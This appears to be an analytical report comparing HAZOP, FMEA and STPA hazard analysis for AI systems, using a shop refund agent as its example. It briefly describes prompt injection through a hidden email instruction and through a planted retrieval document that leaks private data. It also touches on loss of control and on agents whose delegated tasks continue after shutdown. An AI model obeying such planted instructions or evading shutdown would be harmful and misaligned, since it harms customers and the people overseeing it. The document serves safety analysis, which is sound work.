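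Whether ordering a refund is safe depends on the context. A refund order has no duration, so the last row covers the manager's permission, which lasts until the manager withdraws it.

The hidden instruction doesn't appear in this table because it is a cause. The analyst finds it by asking why the agent would order a refund that the shop doesn't owe. The agent's process model may be wrong because it contains a task that appears to come from staff, or the order database may have supplied an old record.

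Leveson and Thomas describe the four ways as "provably complete", meaning that a control action can't be unsafe in any other way. The analyst may still leave out a controller or a context. For example, an analyst can correctly list an unowed refund as unsafe without ever considering emails from strangers.

### Which rows only one method produced

All three analyses reveal the hidden instruction. It appears in the HAZOP as something extra that the agent picks up, in the FMEA as a failure of the language model, and in STPA as one explanation for an unsafe refund.

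Other rows appear in only one of the tables:

- **HAZOP:** the email that software cuts short, the series of small refunds for one order, and the reply about someone else's order.
- **FMEA:** the out-of-date record and the missing payment confirmation.
- **STPA:** the refund that never comes, the refund that comes too early, and the manager who leaves the agent's permission in place.

Many of these differences would disappear in longer tables. A HAZOP team would find the refund that never comes by applying "no" to the payment step, and the premature refund by applying "early". It might also think of the missing confirmation when looking for causes of "more". *Adding Failure Effects to HAZOP* (2008) recommends starting each section of a HAZOP with an analysis of component failures, because this catches most of the causes that the guide words would later bring up. The paper notes that this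 can inhibit lateral thinking, but suggests that teams do little of it anyway after a few days of HAZOP.

The row about the manager is the most distinctive because the manager is not one of the five steps in handling an email, and few engineers would list a person as a component. A HAZOP team could study how the manager supervises the agent, but only if it decided to treat supervision as part of the system. An STPA diagram includes the manager from the start because someone has to direct the agent.

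The methods also treat safeguards differently. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record an unsafe action even if a safeguard should stop it, because the safeguard might not work. Mocellin and colleagues similarly say a HAZOP team should ignore existing protective systems when it assesses consequences. The shop would therefore record an unjustified refund of $500 even though the payment system should block it. In an FMEA, by contrast, a good chance of catching a failure lowers its RPN, so a failure that only one check would catch could rank low.

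### What each method is indexed by

With these methods, engineers analyze one system with a known use at a time, so they don't use headings such as hiring or medicine. They organize the rows of each analysis by what the system's parts do.

| Method | Index | What the team must state first | Where the mechanism appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Part of the process and deviation | The design intent of each part | Causes of the deviation |
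| FMEA | Component and failure mode | What each component should do | Causes of the failure mode |
| STPA | Control action and context | The losses and hazards to avoid | Causes of the unsafe action |

The methods are closer to sorting by failure mechanism than by application, but the team starts from a function rather than a list of mechanisms. It works out how the function could go wrong and only then looks for the mechanism. It records what goes wrong and why in separate columns, whereas Microsoft's catalogue has attacks, tendencies and consequences in one list.

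The application still matters because it determines the agent's purpose. If a hospital used the same agent to book appointments, its engineers would have to rewrite most of the rows, since the purpose would no longer be to "return what the shop owes". They could keep one of the causes, that the model processes all text in the same way. A finding about a mechanism can therefore apply to another use, even though the analysis that produced it usually has to be redone.

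A deviation can only be defined relative to a stated purpose. The $180 payment counts as "more" only because the shop has said that a refund should return the amount it owes.

A stated purpose can also be wrong. The shop's rules let the agent pay refunds under $200 without review, so an unreviewed $180 refund doesn't deviate from them, even though the rule is part of the problem. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to define hazards as departures from a specification, since the specification may be unsafe. The hazard "the shop pays money it doesn't owe" avoids this difficulty because it doesn't mention the rules. But somebody still has to decide what the shop owes, so STPA also needs a purpose, though a less detailed one.

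### Empty cells and missing entries

The European Union's list of high-risk uses has no entry for software that screens tenants. Members of the public pointed out the omission when they responded to a consultation. Readers can't use the list to distinguish a harmless use from one that nobody considered, because both are absent from it.

A grid has a place for failures nobody has seen before, because it has a cell for every combination of property and guide word. If the shop's team examines one property of each of the five steps and applies all eleven guide words, the grid has 5 × 11 = 55 cells. The HAZOP table above fills four of them, which leaves 51 for the team to consider. One of these combines "after" with "reply", so the team asks what would happen if the agent replied too late. For example, the customer might already have got the money back by complaining to the bank, and then receive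 a second refund from the shop.

An empty cell is only useful if people know why it is empty. The team may not have reached it, may have dismissed it as meaningless, or may have discussed it and found no problem. Mocellin and colleagues note that some teams save time by recording only the deviations that lead to a risk. Later readers then can't tell whether the team considered an empty cell or skipped it, so they lose one of the main advantages of a grid.

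STPA also checks for gaps by requiring the analyst to link every unsafe control action to at least one hazard on the list. Suppose the shop had forgotten to list the disclosure of personal details. The analyst, on reaching the agent's replies, would see that sending one customer's address to another is clearly bad but doesn't match any listed hazard. Leveson and Thomas treat this as a sign that a hazard may be missing, and tell the analyst to consider adding one.

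A full grid doesn't mean the system is safe. A team could write "none found" in a cell because the deviation is harmless, or because nobody present knew enough to see the danger.

### Hazards outside the description

All three methods depend on a description of the system and generate no questions about anything it leaves out. A HAZOP team also looks at one part at a time, but in a closely linked system the cause of a deviation may lie in another part. The consultancy GCI says a team can solve this by following each deviation from one part to the next, but that teams often don't do this in practice. In an FMEA, engineers consider only the failure modes of the components on their list. A control structure shows commands and information, but Leveson and Thomas say it doesn't usually capture physical facts such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread.

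People sometimes miss a hazard even when the description of a system includes everything needed to find it. Crawley recounts an investigation into a saline water tank that collapsed on an offshore platform. After rejecting several explanations, the investigators carried out a HAZOP of the drawings. One guide word prompted a team member to realise that water could collect at the low end of a vent pipe, seal it and create a vacuum. The drawings had shown this arrangement all along. Crawley still thinks that a HAZOP before the accident would probably have missed the problem. Unlike a team working before the accident, the investigators knew that the tank had collapsed and that something must explain it.

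A description can also go out of date. The Flixborough explosion happened after engineers built a bypass around a cracked vessel and the bypass leaked. According to Mocellin and colleagues, nobody had fully assessed what the change might do, and a proper review would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. IEC recommends that companies regularly review existing HAZOP studies to see whether the design intent or the hazards have changed.

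The shop could have a similar problem without changing anything itself. If the company that develops the underlying model replaces it with a new version, the agent may start to interpret the manager's instructions differently. The control structure described above doesn't cover this, because it includes only the manager, the agent and the payment system. If the analyst added the developer as another controller, with "update the model" as a control action, the four STPA questions would apply to updates too. The analyst might then ask what happens if an update arrives before the shop has tested the agent with it, or if a needed security fix never arrives. But the method doesn't prompt the analyst to include the developer, so someone at the shop has to know that another company can change the model.

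## Do systematic methods find hazards that lists and brainstorming miss?

An engineer who leaves the model's developer out of a diagram of the shop's refund service may never notice the gap. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a 1978 experiment in which they measured how well people notice such omissions. They removed branches from a diagram of reasons why a car won't start, then asked people how many failures had causes the diagram didn't show.

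### A car that won't start

The diagram was a fault tree, which begins with an unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some college students saw the full version, and others saw one of two pruned versions with three named branches. All of them were warned in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Each student estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch.

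| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | Removed |
| Starting system | 20% | Removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | Removed | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5% | Removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 8% | 47% | 61% |

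Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. When those branches were missing, the share attributed to "all other problems" should have risen by 39 percentage points, but it rose by only 6. With the second pruned tree, it should have risen by 53 points but rose by 15. The students attributed the rest to the branches they could see. In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

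The researchers repeated the experiment with 29 professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Mechanics who saw the first pruned tree put about 22% of failures under "all other problems", but the answers of those who saw the full tree implied that the figure should have been 44%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students moved only 16%. But the groups of mechanics were small, and the mechanics still overlooked more than half of the missing share.

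A risk catalogue with an "other harms" heading resembles a pruned fault tree, so its readers will probably underestimate how much lies outside the named categories. The original paper, *Fault trees*, also reports that people considered a branch more important when the researchers split it in two. Dividing toxic content into a dozen entries could therefore make it seem a bigger problem than listing it once would.

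The experiment shows how lists can mislead people, but it doesn't show that a systematic method would do better. The participants estimated how much was missing but weren't asked to find it. Fault trees also come from a systematic method, and an incomplete FMEA table or STPA diagram could mislead readers in the same way.

### Why people overlooked the missing branches

Psychologists later disagreed about the cause of the effect. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

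- **Availability:** people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The word "battery" brings battery problems to mind, but nothing on a pruned tree does the same for the ignition.
- **Ambiguity:** some causes fit more than one branch. Someone who thinks of a loose cable might count it under "battery" even if the researchers meant it to go under a branch that they had removed.
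- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, so they expect little to be left over.

The experimenters varied how credible the tree's source seemed, and separately observed which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. Availability explained much of the effect, and any ambiguity that the tree's designers couldn't remove added to it. Credibility explained none of it, although participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain.

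The availability explanation suggests that readers of a catalogue need something to bring the missing causes to mind. HAZOP's guide words might do this, but Russo and Kolzow did not test them. If credibility had been the explanation, publishers could have solved the problem by admitting that their lists were incomplete.

### Three methods in a classroom

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. In fault tree analysis, engineers draw a fault tree for a known hazard and look for the smallest combinations of events that could cause it. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly divided into three groups of seven, analysed the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of other aircraft. Each group had two hours' training in each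 method and applied each one to a different system, producing nine reports in total, three for each method.

The researchers counted safety requirements, which are statements of what the software must or must not do. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as those dealing with missing input or wrong output. The averages were:

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of all types found | Time |
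|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did best on both measures but took the longest. The differences in effectiveness between the methods were statistically significant. On average, students found a 36% larger share of the requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but they took 23% longer, so the advantage per hour was only about 10%. They didn't find any of the methods significantly easier to use than the others.

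Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, which normally means the share of the real items that someone finds, but here the total was whatever the three methods had produced. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which can happen only if no two groups reported the same requirement for the same system, or if the total counted shared requirements more than once. The second is much more likely, because any group studying train doors should notice that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving. The measure therefore compares the lengths of the lists and can't show how many requirements STPA found that the other methods missed.

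The second measure is better because it counts each type once, but it may favour STPA. The researchers took their types partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from a classification by Nancy Leveson, who invented STPA. STPA is built around missing feedback, so it will tend to do well when "missing feedback" is one of the types.

The experiment is still useful because the students had similar training and the same time limit, and each method was used on every system. It gives some reason to think that beginners produce longer and more varied lists with STPA. But three reports per method is a very small sample, and an experienced FMEA team might do much better than students who learned the method that day.

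### Two analysts and one braking system

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) reached a different conclusion. They studied a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. Another, who had experience with safety-critical systems, analysed it with FMEA from the same documents, without looking at the earlier results. Both took as long as they needed and estimated that they had spent about the same time.

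The first researcher then matched the two lists, and the second checked the matches and found one more. They sorted the hazards into five types, including software errors, human errors and component interaction errors, because advocates of STPA said it was especially good at finding some of these. The two methods gave similar results overall.

One possible reason for the disagreement with the Stuttgart experiment is that an experienced analyst can use FMEA to find interaction problems, even though looking for them isn't part of the method. But with one analyst per method, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst.

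Earlier comparisons mostly favoured STPA. Sulaman and colleagues describe one on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, in which STPA identified all the causes in the fault trees, plus others involving software and system design. In another, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, STPA led to 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official documents. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who had helped develop STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. Analysts in such studies also often know what the official analysis contains, which makes it easier to look for gaps.

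The kind of system and the kind of failure probably matter too. In a 2007 comparison, also described by Sulaman and colleagues, FMEA was better for failures in a system's inner workings, while a method that starts from ways of misusing the system was better for failures in its interaction with users.

Real accidents suggest a similar division. Slovic and colleagues mention the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems. An STPA analyst would ask what the operators believed and what feedback they had. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, by contrast, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. An STPA diagram could easily have left out where the cables ran.

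Other trials are small as well. *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* had 18 participants and found no significant difference in the number of correct solutions between two kinds of fault tree. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which starts from what a system's functions should do. None of these comparisons included a group that brainstormed or worked from a list of known hazards, so they help an engineer choose between systematic methods but don't show how much any such method adds to brainstorming or a list.

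### Estimating how many hazards two teams missed

Nobody has a complete list of the real hazards in a complex system, so a trial can't directly measure how many each method misses. But if two teams analyse the same system independently, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many hazards there are. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way.

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, another finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team has found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding all the other hazards, its 24 must be about 60% of the total, so the total is about 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. As a formula:

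N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Here *N* is the estimated total, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers each team found, and *m* is the number both found. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, so they probably missed about 4.

The estimate is too low if the teams used the same checklist. Suppose 12 of the 18 shared hazards came from a list that both teams had. Their agreement on those 12 says nothing about how good the teams are at finding unlisted hazards. Without them, the first team found 18 hazards, the second found 12, and they shared 6:

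N = 18 × 12 / 6 = 36 unlisted hazards

Adding back the 12 from the checklist gives a total of 48. The teams found only 36 between them, so they missed about 12, three times the first estimate.

The same problem arises if both teams studied the same textbooks, or if some hazards are much easier to find than others. The opposite error occurs when the teams share few findings because they looked in different places, as a team of programmers and a team of accountants might. The formula then gives too high a total. It also can't account for a hazard that neither team could have found, such as one caused by a company that neither team knows is involved.

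Someone must also decide which findings are the same. If the judge in the first example had matched 16 hazards instead of 18, the estimates would have been 45 hazards in total and 7 missed. Matching isn't trivial, since Sulaman and colleagues changed one match on review.

### Checking a HAZOP against later accidents

Another way to test a hazard analysis is to wait for accidents and see whether the analysts foresaw them. An investigator could take each accident at a chemical plant and look for a matching row in the plant's HAZOP records. This method uses real failures instead of opinions about what might fail, but the sample is biased because companies usually fix the hazards they find.

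Suppose a plant has 100 equally dangerous hazards. The HAZOP team finds 90, and the company fixes 80 of those. Of the 20 that remain, the team found 10 and missed 10. About half of the later accidents will therefore come from hazards that aren't in the HAZOP records, even though the team found 90% of all the hazards.

Poor records cause further errors. A vague row such as "loss of containment" would match almost any leak and make the team look better than it was. Gaps are hard to interpret if the team wrote down only the deviations that seemed risky. Hindsight can also make a missed hazard look easy to find, as with the collapsed water tank that Crawley described.

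### Outages at Google

Google uses STPA, a method with origins in aircraft and machinery, to look for possible outages in its own services, which consist entirely of software. The company's reliability engineers report "increasing success" in finding problems early enough to fix them before they cause an outage.

In an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Google engineers divide any hazard analysis method into three parts: a way to model the system, a theory of how problems occur and a procedure for searching. Their earlier models often showed how data and network requests moved between programs, while STPA models control and feedback. Because STPA and FMEA differ in all three parts, a trial comparing them can't show which difference matters. For example, STPA's advantage might come mostly from its better diagram, which a HAZOP team could also draw.

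Slides from an October 2025 talk, published by USENIX (2025), give the simple example of a system that publishes road closures on Google Maps but fails to mark a road as closed when it should. STPA would class this as a control action that the system failed to give, and an analyst could think of it before anyone wrote the code. The speaker advised looking for such incidents at the design stage instead of writing a report after one happens.

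Google has a strong reason to use whatever prevents outages, so its continued use of STPA is some evidence that the method works. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the company's engineers say they are adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software, which suggests that the full procedure took more effort than they wanted to spend. But the reported "increasing success" isn't a comparison with other methods. To show that STPA finds problems they miss, Google would need a second team to review the same designs using its older methods.

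### Three AI systems

The most detailed application to AI is Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*. They used STPA on three systems:

- a statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection
- a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes and injects it automatically
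- image generators that artists use to draw storyboards for videos

The researchers divided each system into three areas, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it, and drew a control diagram for each. They gathered information from developers and published work, and for the image generators they also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

Many of the failures they identified would not show up in a test of the model alone. For the sepsis system, the team that prepares the data might include medical records that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then appear to predict sepsis when it was only repeating the doctor's suspicion. A doctor might also misunderstand why an alarm went off and order the wrong test. For the image generators, developers might receive the wrong safety requirements, or the right ones too late to meet before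 launch. The researchers also found that model builders often have no way to send feedback to the people who collected the data.

These problems involve communication between people, so a catalogue that covered only the behaviour of models would omit them. A broader catalogue might include them, since Gipiškis and colleagues list companies' actions and failures to act among their risk sources. Rismani and colleagues did not compare their results with another method's or count how many of the hazards were new. They checked their findings with experts and against existing literature, which is a good way to catch mistakes. But checking against the literature can't confirm a new hazard, because a new hazard would not be there.

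The researchers also relied on catalogues. STPA begins with a list of losses, and for AI they found it more appropriate to take these from existing taxonomies, regulations and consultation with affected people. The losses for the image generators included creativity, diversity and accessibility, which a traditional safety engineer would probably leave out. The researchers also needed earlier work on the social effects of AI when they considered hazards. STPA then helped them trace a known kind of harm back to a particular decision. This suggests that lists and systematic methods complement each other, so a trial that made people choose one or the other could underestimate both.

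The researchers drew on the three case studies to write PHASE, a guide for people with no training in system safety. Four people tried an early draft, and the researchers used their comments to make the language clearer. A stronger test would be to give the guide to several new teams and compare the hazards they find with those found by teams that have only a catalogue.

### Language models as analysts

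Both the Stuttgart experiment and Google's changes suggest that STPA takes a lot of work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that software developers rarely use methods such as FMEA and STPA because these methods require experienced specialists and a lot of time. It proposes that language models do part of the work, with people supervising the critical steps. It also works through one example to show that people could have anticipated many problems that seem unforeseeable.

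The example shows how the process could work, but the paper is a position paper and doesn't report a trial. Models have become much more capable since it appeared in February 2025, so they can probably do more of the routine work now. A model could fill in all 55 cells of the refund service's HAZOP grid in minutes, without the mental fatigue that Crawley warned about, but it might not find hazards that people miss.

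A fair trial would have to account for the model's training data. If the model analyses a system whose failures are already public, it may repeat them from that data, and the result will look like foresight. The researchers could avoid this by using a new system, or one whose failures became public only after the model's training ended. They would also need to compare STPA with simply asking the same model to list everything that could go wrong. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the useful answers came from the method or from the training data.

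Two runs of the model would not count as the two independent teams that the overlap formula requires. Both runs would draw on the same training, like human teams sharing a checklist, so they would probably overlook many of the same hazards. Models from different companies might differ more, but they also learn from much of the same public text. Comparing a model's list with one from human engineers who haven't seen it would give a better estimate, though even this could be too low because the engineers have probably read some of the same accident reports.

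## Can these methods be used on an AI system with no fixed purpose?

A language model could fill in a HAZOP grid quickly, but only after someone had described the system and stated what each part is for. The shop could do this for its refund agent. The developer of the model inside the agent can't, because other customers use the same model to review contracts, fix software and write wedding speeches. A made-up court case would be a serious failure in a contract review but could be what a user wanted for a novel.

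FMEA is also difficult to apply because it requires a list of components and their functions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares AI with a power grid. Engineers can draw the grid's generators, transformers and breakers, then combine their failure rates to estimate how often the whole grid will fail. They can't easily divide a neural network in this way. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic because that logic comes from training rather than design. An FMEA team could treat the whole model as one component, as the shop's engineers did, but most of the interesting failures would then be listed in a single row.

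STPA analyses commands and feedback, so it can treat the model as a closed box. But analysts still need to know who controls the model and which losses matter, and both vary between customers. Companies also build products from one another's models and tools. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no standard way to list these dependencies or to decide who is responsible where two parts meet, so risks there can go unnoticed.

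### 700 questions for one use

Suppose a team carries out a HAZOP of an office assistant built on a general-purpose model. It divides the assistant into 20 parts, examines five properties of each and applies seven guide words:

20 × 5 × 7 = 700 questions

At five minutes per question, this would take about 58 hours. If the team repeated the study for each of the 25 uses in the AI Act's Annex III, it would have 17,500 questions and need more than 1,400 hours.

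Much of that work would be repetition. If 16 of the 20 parts work the same way in every use, the team could examine those once, with 16 × 5 × 7 = 560 questions. It would then need only 4 × 5 × 7 = 140 questions about the other four parts for each use.

| Uses | Questions if the team repeats everything | Questions if it examines the 16 shared parts once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 700 |
| 25 | 17,500 | 4,060 |
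| 100 | 70,000 | 14,560 |

AI can do some of this work too, so the number of questions may soon stop being the main obstacle. The harder problem is that nobody can list all the uses, and a team can't ask about a use it hasn't thought of.

### Parts that do have a purpose

An assistant with no fixed purpose still has parts with fairly clear purposes. For example, its permission system should block any action that nobody has approved, whether the assistant is used in a shop or a hospital. A team can apply guide words to such parts without knowing how the assistant will be used. The examples below are invented.

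| Part | Design intent | Guide word and deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Make the change that the agent ordered | Other than: the tool edits the original file instead of a copy |
| Memory | Keep facts that the user wants kept | As well as: the agent also stores an instruction from a web page |
| Permissions | Give the agent access for one task | More: the access continues after the task ends |
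| Human oversight | Let a person stop a harmful action | Late: the warning arrives after the agent has acted |
| Links to other agents | Pass on a task together with its limits | Part of: the second agent receives the task but not the spending limit |

The team couldn't tell from this table how serious each deviation is, because that depends on how the system is used. The team could still give the table to customers, who would then need to rate the deviations but wouldn't have to find them.

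Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, take a similar approach to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They start with a simple arrangement in which people supervise a system that contains AI. They then consider how an advanced AI might weaken each part of this arrangement, including the supervisors' decisions, their understanding of the system, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. The general factors they identify include AI that processes information faster than its supervisors, organisations that come to depend on it, and regulation that lags behind its development.

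The resulting table lists causes without naming any particular application. An analyst whose system includes the same arrangement can use the entries as prompts, much like guide words. Barrett and colleagues also show how engineers can use the table to look for the causes of a hazard in their own system, and how people who write rules for AI can use it to look for the effects of a feature of AI.

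The table covers systems in operation, not their development. It leaves out malicious people, the managers and regulators above the supervisors, and interactions between AI agents. Barrett and colleagues demonstrated it on an example where an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats, but they did not compare it with other methods. They also left open whether it would work for much more advanced AI.

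Ziosi and colleagues found that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on the model's capabilities and propensities, meaning what it can do and what it tends to do. They pay less systematic attention to deployment and to affordances, which are features of the setup that let a model act, such as a tool or access to an account. The EU's code of practice does list affordances as a source of risk. Affordances matter because a model that is fairly harmless in a chat window could do a lot of damage with access to a company's payments. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers may test a model with less effective tools and fewer attempts than its users will have.

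Customers often choose the tools and permissions, which partly excuses developers for not analysing them. But these are among the easiest features to analyse without knowing how the system will be used, and a developer could at least examine the tools it supplies.

### Starting from what the system can do, know and reach

Wisakanto and colleagues avoid the need for a purpose by starting from aspects of the AI system. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely different sequences of events are to end in a serious accident. Their framework has four categories of aspect:

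- **Capabilities** are the tasks that the system can perform, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about fields such as cybersecurity or human psychology.
- **Affordances** are the inputs, settings and surroundings that enable it to act, such as internet access.
- **Impact domains** are the places where harm occurs, among individuals, in society or in the biosphere.

The categories form the top level of a taxonomy with five levels, numbered from 0 to 4.

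| Level | Name | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aspect categories | The four categories above |
| 1 | Aspect groups | The main divisions of each category |
| 2 | Aspects | Specific features, such as managing data autonomously |
| 3 | Hazard clusters | Groups of related hazards |
| 4 | Hazards | Individual hazards, such as AI causing a power grid to fail |

The upper three levels are meant to cover the whole subject. The lower two contain only examples, and assessors must add hazards relevant to the system they are assessing. They can take ideas from experts, language models and existing catalogues. For instance, a list of ordinary hacking techniques includes phishing, which might lead an assessor to consider AI that writes personalised phishing emails.

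Assessors look for hazards by imagining one aspect at a time at the highest level plausible for the system, while everything else stays the same. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. An assessor might ask what a model could do if it reasoned much better but had no additional knowledge or access. Assessors also consider harm from both competence and incompetence. For example, an agent that plans well but doesn't understand side effects could carry out an unsafe plan very efficiently.

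Assessors then look at combinations of aspects. Twenty aspects form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the framework has assessors examine pairs, but for larger groups it relies mainly on threats that people already know or can imagine.

One worked example resembles the refund incident. A system adds outside documents to its reference library, and an attacker plants one that contains instructions. The system retrieves the document while answering an ordinary query, follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider. An assessor could identify this failure by considering the system's ability to manage data, without knowing whether the library belongs to a law firm or a hospital. But Wisakanto and colleagues took the failure from Microsoft's 2025 catalogue, so the example doesn't show that an assessor using their framework would have found it.

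Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let the categories overlap because real risks cross their boundaries. An assessor might identify the same cyberattack by considering the system's reasoning ability, its knowledge of software or its access to a network. This overlap is useful in a search because it gives assessors several chances to notice a hazard. But when the framework's workbook later combines the estimates into a report card, assessors could count an event twice if they don't recognise that two routes lead to it, like the shop manager who added overlapping probabilities.

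The framework favours breadth over detail. Assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, which Wisakanto and colleagues defend as preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". This is reasonable when the aim is to find unlisted hazards, because precise estimates don't help with hazards that nobody has noticed.

A more awkward problem is that bottleneck analysis requires an upper limit for each ability, while tests give only a lower one, as Wisakanto and colleagues themselves point out. A model that fails a task might succeed with better instructions or tools, so the assessors must judge for themselves how capable it could plausibly be.

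### A behaviour specification as the design intent

Some developers publish a description of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A HAZOP team could try to use this description as the missing design intent. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Design intent serves the same purpose in a chemical plant. Touzet and colleagues already use the Spec in a similar way in an STPA example, where an automated system checks a model's outputs against company policy. The unsafe control action is approving a dangerous request that a user has disguised.

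OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Parts of the new Spec are still specific enough that HAZOP guide words would work well on them, such as the rules on memory, payments and oversight described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article for IT professionals.

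| What GPT, OpenAI's model, should do | Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep private facts out of messages where they don't belong | As well as | An email to colleagues also reveals the user's pregnancy |
| Treat a one-off request as a one-off | More | GPT applies the request to every later report |
| Ask before paying a bill if the bank details have changed | After | GPT pays first and asks afterwards |
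| Accept being shut down | Part of | GPT stops, but the tasks it gave to other agents continue |

The pregnancy example is OpenAI's own, and the other three deviations are invented. All four could occur in many uses, so the Spec supplies some of the intent that a general-purpose model otherwise lacks.

The five values are harder to use. "Less care" means little unless someone has said how much care is enough, and the values can conflict. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says that they often do, and complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to help with difficult cases. Suppose a user asks GPT to send an angry email. Under the revised Spec, GPT can point out that the user may regret it, but should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Two testers could easily disagree about whether one mild warning is enough, and therefore about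 whether to record a deviation.

The Spec also doesn't state the purpose of any particular task. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command in which developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. GPT should approach questions objectively by default, but a user can explicitly ask it to argue for one side, so whether a one-sided essay is a deviation depends on the conversation. The HAZOP team can use the Spec's procedure to work out the design intent only if it knows what the developer and the user asked for.

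The Spec also leaves out much of the surrounding system. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which includes features such as memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. The shop couldn't use it to decide which refunds a person should review. It also wouldn't define correct behaviour for a group of agents in which each might serve its own user faithfully while interfering with the others.

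A change to a specification can also change what counts as a failure. In the October revision, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from a level users can't override to one they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference. In principle, though, if a user explicitly waives the rule and the agent then damages someone else's files, a HAZOP team that relied on this rule alone would have no deviation to record. STPA is safer here because the analyst starts from losses. The analyst could take some of these from the red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which rule out using its models to facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence. Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in the revision. The analyst would have to add everyday losses, such as loss of money or privacy, preferably after asking people outside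 OpenAI.

Once a team has found a deviation, the revised Spec does not help much in identifying the mechanism behind it. According to Mowshowitz, the previous version listed three sources of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new list separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users and developers, which makes prompt injection easier to classify. But it also merges misaligned goals and execution errors into a single category of failures that originate with GPT. An agent that knowingly overloads a power line therefore falls into the same category as one that does so unknowingly, although Google DeepMind distinguishes the two cases. Mowshowitz would prefer four categories, which seems better for anyone who wants to fix the failures.

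OpenAI already expects some deviations from the Spec. It says that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, partly because training can't cover every situation and a model may learn the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. The company has published test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, which should help to find departures from known rules. But OpenAI also compares the Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case, and new failure modes are most likely to appear in the unanticipated cases.

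### Effects on society

Even if all three approaches work for a single AI system, they may not be able to deal with its effects on society. Engineers developed HAZOP and FMEA for systems with clear boundaries. Ziosi and colleagues say that general-purpose AI strains such methods, partly because its interactions are non-linear, so a small change can have a disproportionately large effect. They cite Koessler and Schuett, who recommend working backwards from possible consequences to find sources of AI risk, but consider the usual diagram for this unsuitable for competition between companies. If one company shortens its safety tests, a rival may shorten its own even further, and the first may then respond again. A hazard analysis of either company's product could be accurate when completed and still miss this cycle.

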